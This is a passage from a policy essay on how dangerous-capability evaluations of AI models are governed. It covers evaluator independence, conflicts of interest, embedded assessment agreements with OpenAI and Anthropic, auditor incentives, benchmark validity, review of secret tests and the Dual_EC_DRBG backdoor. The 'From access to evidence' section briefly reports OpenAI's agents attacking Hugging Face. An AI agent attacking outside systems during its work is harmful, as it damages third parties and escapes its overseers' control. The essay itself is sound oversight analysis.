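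An evaluator who isn't independent can also weaken the standard. Suppose an otherwise strict standard asks for "reasonable effort" at elicitation. An evaluator who hopes the developer will invite them back can stop after 40 hours instead of 200 without breaking any rule. The standard's writers will rely on results like this when they revise it, and such results make dangerous capabilities look further away than they are.

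*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the work between private auditors and public authorities, roughly as financial auditing already does. Private auditors would use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. Public authorities would set minimum requirements for the auditors' competence and independence, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading audits.

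In AI, a small group of people currently both writes evaluation standards and applies them. Conrad Stosz, for example, is head of governance at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that evaluates models. He also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that publishes a standard for evaluators, and he is one of Brundage's co-authors. These roles are public, and a young field has few experts. But anyone who will apply a standard knows which clauses would bring them work or make it easier, so a standard for dangerous capabilities also needs writers who don't expect to earn money by applying it.

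### Seven facts to check

Nobody can inspect a person's independence directly, but an outsider can check the facts that threaten it.

Employment is the easiest tie to check. A developer's staff can't independently evaluate its models, and neither can the staff of a firm it owns. Social ties are harder to check because payroll records don't show them. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies. Some people on one of its evaluations had "close personal relationships" with such staff.

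An expert who has left an AI developer may still own shares in it. Suppose a former employee on a standards committee holds $2 million of the developer's shares, and a strict threshold would cut the share price by 5%. She would lose $100,000 if the committee adopted it. The committee can detect this conflict of interest only if its members have to declare their holdings.

The source of funding matters to an evaluator's independence because the funder can withdraw the money. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would embed evaluators from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and pay for the work itself. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the work was urgent and that, in the long term, the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Accenture has a separate deal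 with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that the two companies' press releases didn't mention the potential conflict of interest.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access to its models. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and its free use of computing power, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with those companies. Outsiders therefore need to know who grants access and who can withdraw it.

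Editorial control means deciding what the final report says. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, sets out the terms of a six-week project. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI will see it before publication and may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models may be more capable than any on sale, so the restriction could keep the public from seeing the findings most relevant to future danger.

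A developer can retaliate against an evaluator by suing it, ending its contract or withholding the next model. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) describes a workshop that year where the researcher Deb Raji listed the lack of protection from retaliation among the barriers that AI auditors face. Employees who talk to evaluators can face retaliation too. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three people who it said had violated its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't easily settle who is right, but they can check whether employees had a written rule beforehand on what they were allowed to share.

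The last fact to check is later employment, since an evaluator may be reluctant to offend a company they hope to join. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and audit roles. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the company's protocols. The length of a cooling-off period matters, since few people would change their plans over a one-month wait.

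People who write standards usually don't need a developer's permission to work, so employment, equity and later jobs matter most for their independence. Evaluators' independence is at risk on all seven points.

### AEF-1 and the letter of September 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum has turned much of this into written conditions. Its standard, AEF-1, sets "minimum operating conditions" for third-party evaluations and includes questions about the conditions of the work and conflicts of interest. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, names Transluce, METR and SecureBio (a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities) as early adopters of AEF-1. All three are evaluators, so they can use the standard to disclose poor conditions but can't force a developer to improve them.

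AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model before its release, it agreed to five, reduced the scope of its work, and received four, as NPR reports from SecureBio's disclosure. Without AEF-1, few readers would have known that the evaluators had a fifth of the recommended time. But OpenAI still released the model on its own schedule.

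The letter, dated 18 September, goes further and addresses developers directly. It says that evaluators embedded in a company should keep "full editorial control", and that their organisations should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developer or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic appears to break the condition on other business. Equity held by individual evaluators is subject only to a general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts, not a ban.

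Transluce's pilot shows how far an actual agreement falls short of the letter:

| Subject | Condition in the letter | Terms of Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No payment that depends on findings | No payment at all; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access | Equivalent to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations; OpenAI decides on further requests |
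| Publication | Time-limited redaction, only to protect listed interests such as security and privacy | OpenAI may request redaction of any non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Full report goes to a board committee, which Transluce may also approach directly if other channels fail |
| Retaliation | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding | None among the terms Transluce lists |

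OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable because they will handle trade secrets, but requiring its approval gives OpenAI a veto over who examines it.

Transluce was one of four organisations that signed such agreements, along with METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Apollo's evaluators may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company has the final say on much of the investigation. The magazine's parent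 organisation is suing OpenAI and discloses this under the article, as evaluators should disclose their own conflicts of interest.

OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with voluntarily choosing credible partners but concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise. This assessment seems fair. The agreements also include a useful safeguard in that Transluce will report which access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

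### What changed when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each large polluter there had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test another system and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

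The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system for two years. In that group, they also chose each factory's auditor at random. A common pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a factory could no longer reward a favourable report. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings as back-checks. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the readings matched the back-checks.

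Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Factories responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

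Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one because their incentives were different. This is a strong reason to regulate the relationship between evaluators and developers instead of relying on evaluators' integrity.

The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it can't show what a common pool would achieve alone. Yet the pool is the part of the design that appears most often in AI proposals. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a shared fund paid for by frontier developers, with the first money coming from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A pool would help an evaluator funded by fees, but it would do little for METR, which takes no fees and depends on developers for access.

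Random assignment is also harder in AI. Gujarat had many auditors who could all take the same readings, but there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations, and they specialise in different dangers. A lottery between two qualified biology laboratories would create only a little uncertainty about which one would evaluate a developer's model. The law also required Gujarat's factories to submit to audits, while AI developers can often decline evaluation.

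Back-checks would be less reliable for AI evaluations than for pollution audits. A second engineer can measure what a chimney actually emits, but if a second team also fails to get dangerous help from a model, it may have missed the same thing as the first. Random back-checks are still worth adopting, even without a common pool, because evaluators have less reason to stop early when they know another team may repeat their work.

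### A shortage of outsiders

Most people who understand these models well learned by working for the companies that build them, or alongside people who do. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A strict independence rule could leave a committee without members who understand the subject.

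How many experts count as independent depends on which ties a rule forbids. Suppose 40 people could competently write a standard for tests of cyberattack capabilities. Thirty of them have worked for a developer, 12 of those within the past two years. A lifetime ban on people who have worked for a developer leaves 10 candidates, while a two-year cooling-off period leaves 28. The lifetime ban excludes 18 more people, whose knowledge may still be useful and whose loyalty has had time to fade. If they have also sold their shares, little of the original conflict of interest remains.

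Much of the relevant expertise also lies outside AI companies. Biologists can judge laboratory tasks, and statisticians can judge whether a trial is large enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting when no single organisation has all the skills an audit needs. A standards committee needs perhaps 15 people, far fewer than the evaluators who will apply its work, so it can be stricter about whom it admits. Current employees and shareholders of developers can still explain to the committee how the models work without deciding what the standard requires.

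### Findings that depend on goodwill

An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not get access to the developer's next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as examples of what happens when financial auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI evaluators have even fewer developers to work with.

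Evaluators sometimes publish unwelcome findings despite depending on the companies they evaluate. METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, for example, raised concerns about how far the company was using AI to speed up the development of new models. But such reports don't show how often evaluators soften their wording or drop a line of inquiry, because outsiders can't see what the evaluators would otherwise have written.

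Disclosure helps readers discount a result, but only a right of access prevents a developer from shutting out an evaluator over a harsh report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, evaluators would become "independent verification organizations". Fathom, a nonprofit that helped draft the bill, proposes that the government license these organisations and authorise them to test whether companies meet safety criteria. California's governor has signed two laws on such bodies, with support from both Anthropic and OpenAI, CNBC reports. Officials can put political pressure on the bodies they license, but developers would no longer be able to retaliate against evaluators by denying them access.

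Technology can reduce the dependence a little. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini model by AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage directs. AVERI sent encrypted questions into a secure computing environment where the model ran, so Google couldn't see the questions and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights. AVERI alone graded the answers. But AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence, and no safety score for Gemini became public.

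### Evaluators have an interest too

A standard that requires more evaluation creates more work for evaluators. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 within the year. The heads of Vals AI and Transluce both signed the September letter, and Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Anyone who discounts a developer's view of how much testing is necessary should also discount the views of these evaluators.

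Evaluators profit from extra tests, so they are usually biased in the opposite direction from developers, who profit from lax thresholds. An unnecessary test takes time and money, but this is generally less harmful than a lax threshold, which may let a dangerous model through. Unnecessary tests could still do serious harm if small developers couldn't afford them, or if evaluators wrote their own products into the standard. An evaluator that depends on developers for access may instead share their preference for a lenient test.

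The sensible remedy is to let evaluators advise on which tests are feasible and have others decide which are compulsory. The standard's writers can drop any test whose result would not change a decision. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the board that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron scandal. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards.

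### From access to evidence

Even a fully independent evaluator with on-site access may learn little. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to analyze that they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents, and they acknowledged that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

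*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by a writer worried about human extinction, argues that evaluations ended up helping AI companies. A clean report with weak evidence behind it could do so by lending a developer the outside evaluator's reputation. Evaluators should therefore state how much their reports can support, but going back to companies grading themselves would be a poor response.

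Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety. At the fourth level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The first level matched best practice when the paper was written, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach the second level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

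The levels would let a reader tell a week of testing through a public interface from months of work with internal records, even if both ended in a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when their main assumptions no longer hold, for example because the developer has changed the model. They warn of the "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less.

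An assurance level shows how far an auditor had to trust the company, but not whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure (their construct validity). Even an auditor with complete access could verify every score on a badly chosen test.

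## Breadth of scientific input, and review when tests must stay secret

Choosing a good test for a dangerous capability takes more knowledge than any one profession has. In the biological example, the standard restricts a model that raises novices' success at a laboratory task by 20 percentage points or more. Specialists in different fields have to decide who counts as a novice, which task to set, how to run the model, what success would show, and how many people to recruit.

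### One threshold, five kinds of knowledge

People who study attackers, such as intelligence analysts and historians of weapons programmes, can describe the novice attacker. They know something about how much money and patience such people have had, and whether they worked alone. Without their advice, the drafters may picture an attacker who thinks like a scientist, and test for help that a real attacker would never ask for.

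Virologists can choose the tasks for a test of biological capabilities, because they know which steps beginners fail at. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) sets out the plans of a group run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI. The paper links a test score to risk only where the measured capability would weaken a bottleneck on the way to harm or make the harm worse. A high score on a knowledge test may mean little if attackers still lack materials or practical skill. A model that can work out why an experiment failed is more worrying, because it may get a novice past a step they couldn't otherwise complete. Drafters who don't know where the bottlenecks are will probably test whatever is easiest to write questions about. For a standard on cyberattacks, network security specialists would choose the tasks.

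Machine learning researchers know how to get a model to perform at its best. Even a seemingly trivial setting, such as whether the model runs at "high" or "max" reasoning effort, can change its score, and NTI notes that evaluators don't always report it. If nobody on the committee knows which settings matter, the standard won't specify them, and two honest laboratories will get different results.

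Measurement specialists, many of them trained in psychology or education, ask what a score means. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version where each question had one correct answer to choose, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. When SecureBio, which makes the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden progress, though OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after OpenAI's report. The harder format also left room for later models to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% without OpenAI's Codex software, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol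 Pre-Release Testing Report*.

Statisticians work out how large the trial has to be, and a committee without one could easily write a rule that most harmless models would fail. Suppose the limit is a 20-point uplift, 24% of novices finish the task unaided, and the model truly raises this to 44%. A trial with 50 people in each group would detect a statistically significant difference only about 58% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the trial needs about 84 people in each group ((1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 × 0.76 + 0.44 × 0.56)/0.20²). Showing that a model is under the limit can take far more people. If the true uplift is 10 points and the standard requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below 20, the trial needs about 320 people per group for the model to have an 80% chance of passing.

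The five kinds of specialist also need to work together, because an attack is a chain of steps. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a novice who reaches each step has a 24%, 10%, 50% and 50% chance, respectively, of completing it. The chance of completing all four is 0.6%. A model that raises the first chance to 44% raises the total to 1.1%. If the model also raises the second from 10% to 30%, the total becomes 3.3%, but a trial of the first step alone would measure the same 20-point increase in both cases.

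Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues conclude in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that no single research tradition is enough to model such chains. Nuclear engineers have good methods for combining probabilities, but these assume that people can list the ways a system might fail. Cybersecurity's methods for quantifying risk were built around human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable.

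### What 29 reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks had established construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. Then 29 specialists read these and kept 445. For each benchmark, they recorded what its makers wanted to measure, which tasks and scoring they used, and what they claimed to have found.

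Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Some benchmark makers reused questions because they were convenient, which can distort results in ways that are hard to see. For instance, exams that forbid calculators use easy numbers, so a model's score on them won't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

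One would expect these mistakes from computer scientists working without statisticians or measurement specialists. But tight deadlines or a lack of money could also produce them, and the review can't show that narrow input was the cause because it didn't compare mixed teams with narrow ones. It also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those in specialist journals, which include many tests of dangerous capabilities.

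The reviewers were experts in machine learning and language processing, and they often disagreed. Two of them independently assessed each of 46 papers, with an average agreement score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On a yes-or-no question, that score means agreeing about 76% of the time. Different reviewers would therefore reach different verdicts under a standard that only required a "valid" test.

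Biology tests have a similar gap between questions and real tasks. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model outscored all the human experts on the fixed question sets. Its results were strong but less conclusive on tasks that required it to act over several steps, which are closer to what an attacker would want from it.

### Four properties and a proposed taskforce

A year before that review, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed four properties that evaluations of general-purpose AI should have, as a starting point. It was a working paper and had not yet been formally peer reviewed.

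| Property | Meaning | Practices that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is true of the test setting and does not come from a faulty method | Large enough samples; evidence that the model did not train on the test |
| External validity | The result is a guide to behaviour outside the test; this includes construct validity | Help from domain experts in designing the test; strong elicitation |
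| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results | Secure release of data and code; full records of the method |
| Portability | Different institutions can run the test easily on their own systems | Software that works with any model |

A multiple-choice quiz can be highly reproducible and portable but a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory. A trial with hundreds of novices may be a much better guide, but hardly anyone could afford to repeat it. If most of the drafters are software engineers, they may favour the quiz because its strengths are the ones they can check without a laboratory.

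Paskov and colleagues proposed that an EU taskforce of vetted independent researchers maintain the standards and publish updates every twelve months, or sooner if something urgent came up. Members would come from universities, civil society, audit organisations and regulators, along with government experts serving in a personal capacity. The taskforce could sit within the AI Act's Scientific Panel, whose members must be independent of industry, or its Advisory Forum, which may include industry experts.

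This membership list sorts people by employer, so a committee could fill every category with machine learning engineers and include no one with experience growing viruses. Paskov and colleagues want domain experts to help design the tests, but a standard-setting body should go further and publish which member covers each discipline, so that outsiders can spot gaps before drafting starts.

### STREAM, a standard written by consultation

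*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for how developers report chemical and biological benchmark results, and one of the few in this field whose drafting is described in some detail. Its eight authors included staff of METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Three lead authors separately expanded an existing checklist and then merged their drafts.

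They next asked 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for comments. They chose people with experience in transparency standards for AI safety, the design of chemical and biological evaluations, or research on the misuse of chemistry and biology. They did not select for expertise in statistics or measurement theory, although many of STREAM's requirements concern sample sizes, uncertainty and agreement between graders.

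The drafters removed items when it was unclear what outside readers would learn from them. They also replaced vague questions, such as how the developer made the test, with specific ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. Both changes make it harder for developers to technically comply while revealing little. Other changes eased the burden on developers. The drafters adjusted the standard after hearing from companies and evaluators, and adapted or dropped criteria that experts considered too sensitive. A drafting team that drops criteria should publish what it dropped and why, so readers can judge whether the reason was security or convenience.

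STREAM's final version has 28 criteria. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it and nothing otherwise. To see whether different people would reach similar scores, McCaslin and colleagues had five people apply a nearly final version to two recent model reports, then used their feedback to clarify the wording. This is a sensible way to find ambiguous sentences, but five people and two reports are too few to establish how often people outside the project would agree.

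Reed and colleagues later applied STREAM to reports on three models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently scored most of the evaluations, and all three authors then met to settle differences, usually by consensus and in a few cases by majority vote. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment. For seven of the criteria, no report earned even partial credit. These included giving a sample question and stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. All three scorers had helped to write STREAM, so their agreement is weak evidence that outsiders would read it the same way.

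STREAM assesses only how tests are reported. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can comply fully even if its test is badly designed, as long as the report gives readers enough information to see the test's flaws. Consultation made the standard clearer and more practical, but someone with the right expertise still has to read the reports.

### When the experts disagree

Suppose a virologist on the committee wants a limit of 10 points and a machine learning researcher wants 30. They may disagree about the evidence, about which attacker to guard against, or about how much risk is tolerable. NTI plans an exercise to separate these sources of disagreement. Participants will use the same finding to make decisions about safeguards and release, then work out where their answers diverged. If the two committee members disagree only about how much risk is tolerable, more science won't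 settle their disagreement.

Most standards bodies try to resolve scientific disagreements by consensus, which usually means that no important group remains opposed. This obliges the majority to answer objections, but it also favours whatever happens by default if nobody can agree. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, consulted experts for its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Many of them wanted developers to publish the techniques they use to enhance a model for testing. Others objected, and without a consensus for publication the techniques stayed in a restricted category. If publication had been the default, the techniques would have been published despite the same disagreement.

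Voting avoids deadlock, and a published count shows how divided the experts were. In 2012 an American advisory board on biosecurity voted 12 to 6 for publishing a revised study of bird flu that could spread between ferrets. Officials could see that a third of the board still objected, which a recommendation without the count would have hidden. But a committee can't determine by vote whether its only statistician is right about the sample size.

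Structured expert elicitation works better when the dispute is about a quantity. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates with their reasons, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with eminent experts. Another method gives more weight to experts who did well on related questions with known answers, though there are few such questions about catastrophic attacks. Jackson and colleagues also note that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from domain experts.

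Committees should publish the spread of these estimates as well as the median. Suppose eight experts put a novice's chance of completing the second step of the attack, with the model's help, at 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60%. The median is 17.5%, but the highest estimate implies twelve times the total risk of the lowest, because total risk is proportional to the chance of completing this step.

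Dissenters can also publish their reasons. STREAM asks developers to report notable disagreements over their results and explain how they dealt with them, and a standards committee could do the same for its own text. Opponents of the standard will quote the dissent, but anyone who later revises the standard will know which assumptions to check first. A right of appeal, which ANSI already requires, helps members whom the committee ignored. But appeals usually test only whether a committee followed its procedures, so a statistician whose objection was answered incorrectly may have no remedy. Appeals on technical objections should go to specialists who had no part in the draft.

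### Delay, dilution and empty seats

This consultation takes time, and the models keep changing. Paskov and colleagues warn that bureaucracy, conflict-of-interest rules and the need for consensus could leave their taskforce unable to keep up. Consulting widely can also produce vague wording that participants accept because each can interpret it differently.

Neither problem requires a narrow committee. STREAM had three lead authors and 23 reviewers, so a small group drafted it and a larger one looked for mistakes. A body can set a deadline for comments and let each discipline lead on its own question, so that virologists don't spend time debating statistics. Some delay will remain, which is worth accepting for a threshold that will govern many releases, but less so for the layout of a reporting form.

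A more awkward objection is that inviting people doesn't give them influence. Nearly a thousand people took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but we can't tell from that number whose comments changed the text. NTI convenes a group of evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US, which is valuable because they otherwise have little technical contact. But all the participants belong to organisations that develop or run biological evaluations, and the group doesn't publish its membership, so outsiders can't tell how many disciplines it covers.

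Standard-setting bodies can show who influenced a standard by publishing each comment with the drafters' response and any resulting change. Readers would then notice if, for example, the drafters had rejected every substantive comment from virologists. However, some comments on dangerous capabilities are too sensitive to publish, and so are many of the tests.

### Reviewing a test that must stay secret

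Evaluators keep test material secret for two reasons. Some of it could help an attacker and will stay hazardous for years. Other material is harmless but loses its value as a test once developers can train models on it. Evaluators can publish the harmless material after they retire it, so its secrecy should have an end date.

Tiered disclosure is meant to give each audience as much information as is safe. Under the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, the public would get the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks of officials, researchers and other developers would also see detailed threat models and methods. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets would go only to those directly responsible for dealing with the risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*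 (2026) summarises a similar proposal from its Canadian counterpart, under which evaluators would be as open as possible about aims and methods but withhold hazardous datasets and ways round a model's safeguards.

The difficult cases are claims that a model can't do something dangerous. Readers can judge such a claim only if they know how hard the evaluators tried, and the Forum's scheme withholds that information by default. Some of the experts it consulted argued for more openness about these claims. They have the better argument, since a report that a model failed gives attackers less to work with. The Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent as a compromise. STREAM calls for a list of the elicitation methods, and lets developers give the sensitive details to an independent party that vouches for them in the report.

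Somebody also has to decide what counts as hazardous, and a developer may be tempted to include any results that embarrass it. SecureBio withholds material that appears on a list of hazardous biological topics or that outside advisers consider dangerous. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results. SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions, and every evaluation standard could adopt the same rule.

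Reviewers with official permission to see secret material can check what the public can't, but they may miss flaws outside the question they are given. In 1993 the US government let five outside cryptographers examine Skipjack, a secret cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed for a chip called Clipper. They reported that they had found no practical way to break it, though their report covered only the cipher. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the chip's mechanism for letting the authorities decrypt messages. The mechanism relied on a checksum so short that a forgery would pass after about 65,000 attempts on average. A panel reviewing a biological test should therefore choose its own questions. It should also cover all the relevant disciplines, which is hard when vetting is slow and excludes many foreigners.

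The other reason for secrecy is to prevent anyone from training a model on the test, so evaluators keep the content of held-out tests from developers. SecureBio keeps one set of tasks entirely in-house and regularly compares models' scores on it with their scores on its other tasks. If a model gets 80% on the shared tasks and 60% on equally hard private ones, it has probably learned the shared ones. SecureBio also plants "canary strings" in its files, which are unusual sequences of characters that help reveal whether a test has leaked. It gives developers only summary scores, so they can't tell which questions to work on.

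When a test is kept secret, a mistake in its answer key can survive for years because no outsider sees it. Such tests therefore need cleared reviewers, ideally including some who didn't help write the questions and have no stake in the test's reputation.

### What closed expertise cost cryptography

Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper can't predict. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four methods of generating them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones.

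The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the *x*-coordinate of *sQ* and uses the *x*-coordinate of *sP* as its next secret.

Whoever chose the points could have picked a number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. They could then take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 bits that the generator leaves out to recover *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which reveals the next secret and every number after it. Someone without *d* can't do this or prove that anyone else has *d*.

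The standard didn't explain where the points came from. Emails that NIST later released show that John Kelsey, one of its cryptographers, asked about this in 2004. Another drafter replied that the NSA had rejected generating *Q* in a way that others could check, and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a conference how a back door could work, but NIST kept the method in the standard. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that leaked NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised people to stop using the method, and later removed it from the standard.

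By then companies had built the generator into their products. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced the *Q* in Juniper's version of the generator, which would have let anyone who knew the matching *d* read encrypted traffic.

Secrecy was only part of the failure, because NIST had published the draft and outsiders raised the right objection within about a year of adoption. But NIST relied on the NSA for expertise and did not insist on an answer. The drafters of a biological standard would repeat the mistake if they justified the 20-point limit with secret intelligence that no independent member had seen.

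NIST's advisory committee asked seven outside experts to examine the affair, and in 2014 it published their individual assessments alongside its own recommendations. The committee urged NIST to hire more cryptographers and to be able to reject the NSA's advice. In 2016 NIST adopted a process that kept the legally required consultation with the NSA but committed NIST to principles that included transparency, openness and balance.

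Also in 2016, NIST invited cryptographers everywhere to propose ciphers that could withstand quantum computers, and to attack each other's proposals. One candidate, SIKE, survived for years until Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core and used a 1997 geometry theorem that few cryptographers knew. A closed panel of cryptographers might well have approved SIKE.

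Cryptographers can be this open because a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Much of an evaluation standard can work the same way, with public methods, scoring rules and sample sizes, but secret questions. This doesn't work when the method is itself hazardous, as a detailed plan of attack would be. In those cases the standard-setting body needs reviewers whom the test's authors did not choose and who have the power to delay adoption until somebody answers a question like Kelsey's.

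## What role commercially interested parties may have

If the leaked memos are accurate, the NSA steered a cryptographic standard so that it could spy. A developer might steer an evaluation standard for a more ordinary reason, to sell its model. Developers are the most obvious interested parties, but they also know more about the models than anyone else, so excluding them would mean losing some of that knowledge.

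### The case for keeping developers out

The case for excluding commercially interested parties starts with how much a threshold can affect their revenue. In the biological example, a developer can't put a model that reaches the 20-point limit on general sale without extra safeguards. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $300 million a month, and the safeguards would take four months to build. Scoring below the limit is then worth up to $1.2 billion to the developer.

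The developer gains from a lenient standard. It can argue for a limit of 25 points, for a comparison group that uses last year's chatbot, or for fewer hours of elicitation. These arguments can be honest. An engineer who has spent two years on a model may sincerely believe that it is harmless and that a strict test would only raise false alarms.

Outsiders can't easily detect leniency in a standard. A clause about the comparison group looks like a technical detail, and few readers will work out how it affects the score. A lenient threshold also causes no visible failure until somebody carries out an attack, and even then investigators may never learn what help the attacker had.

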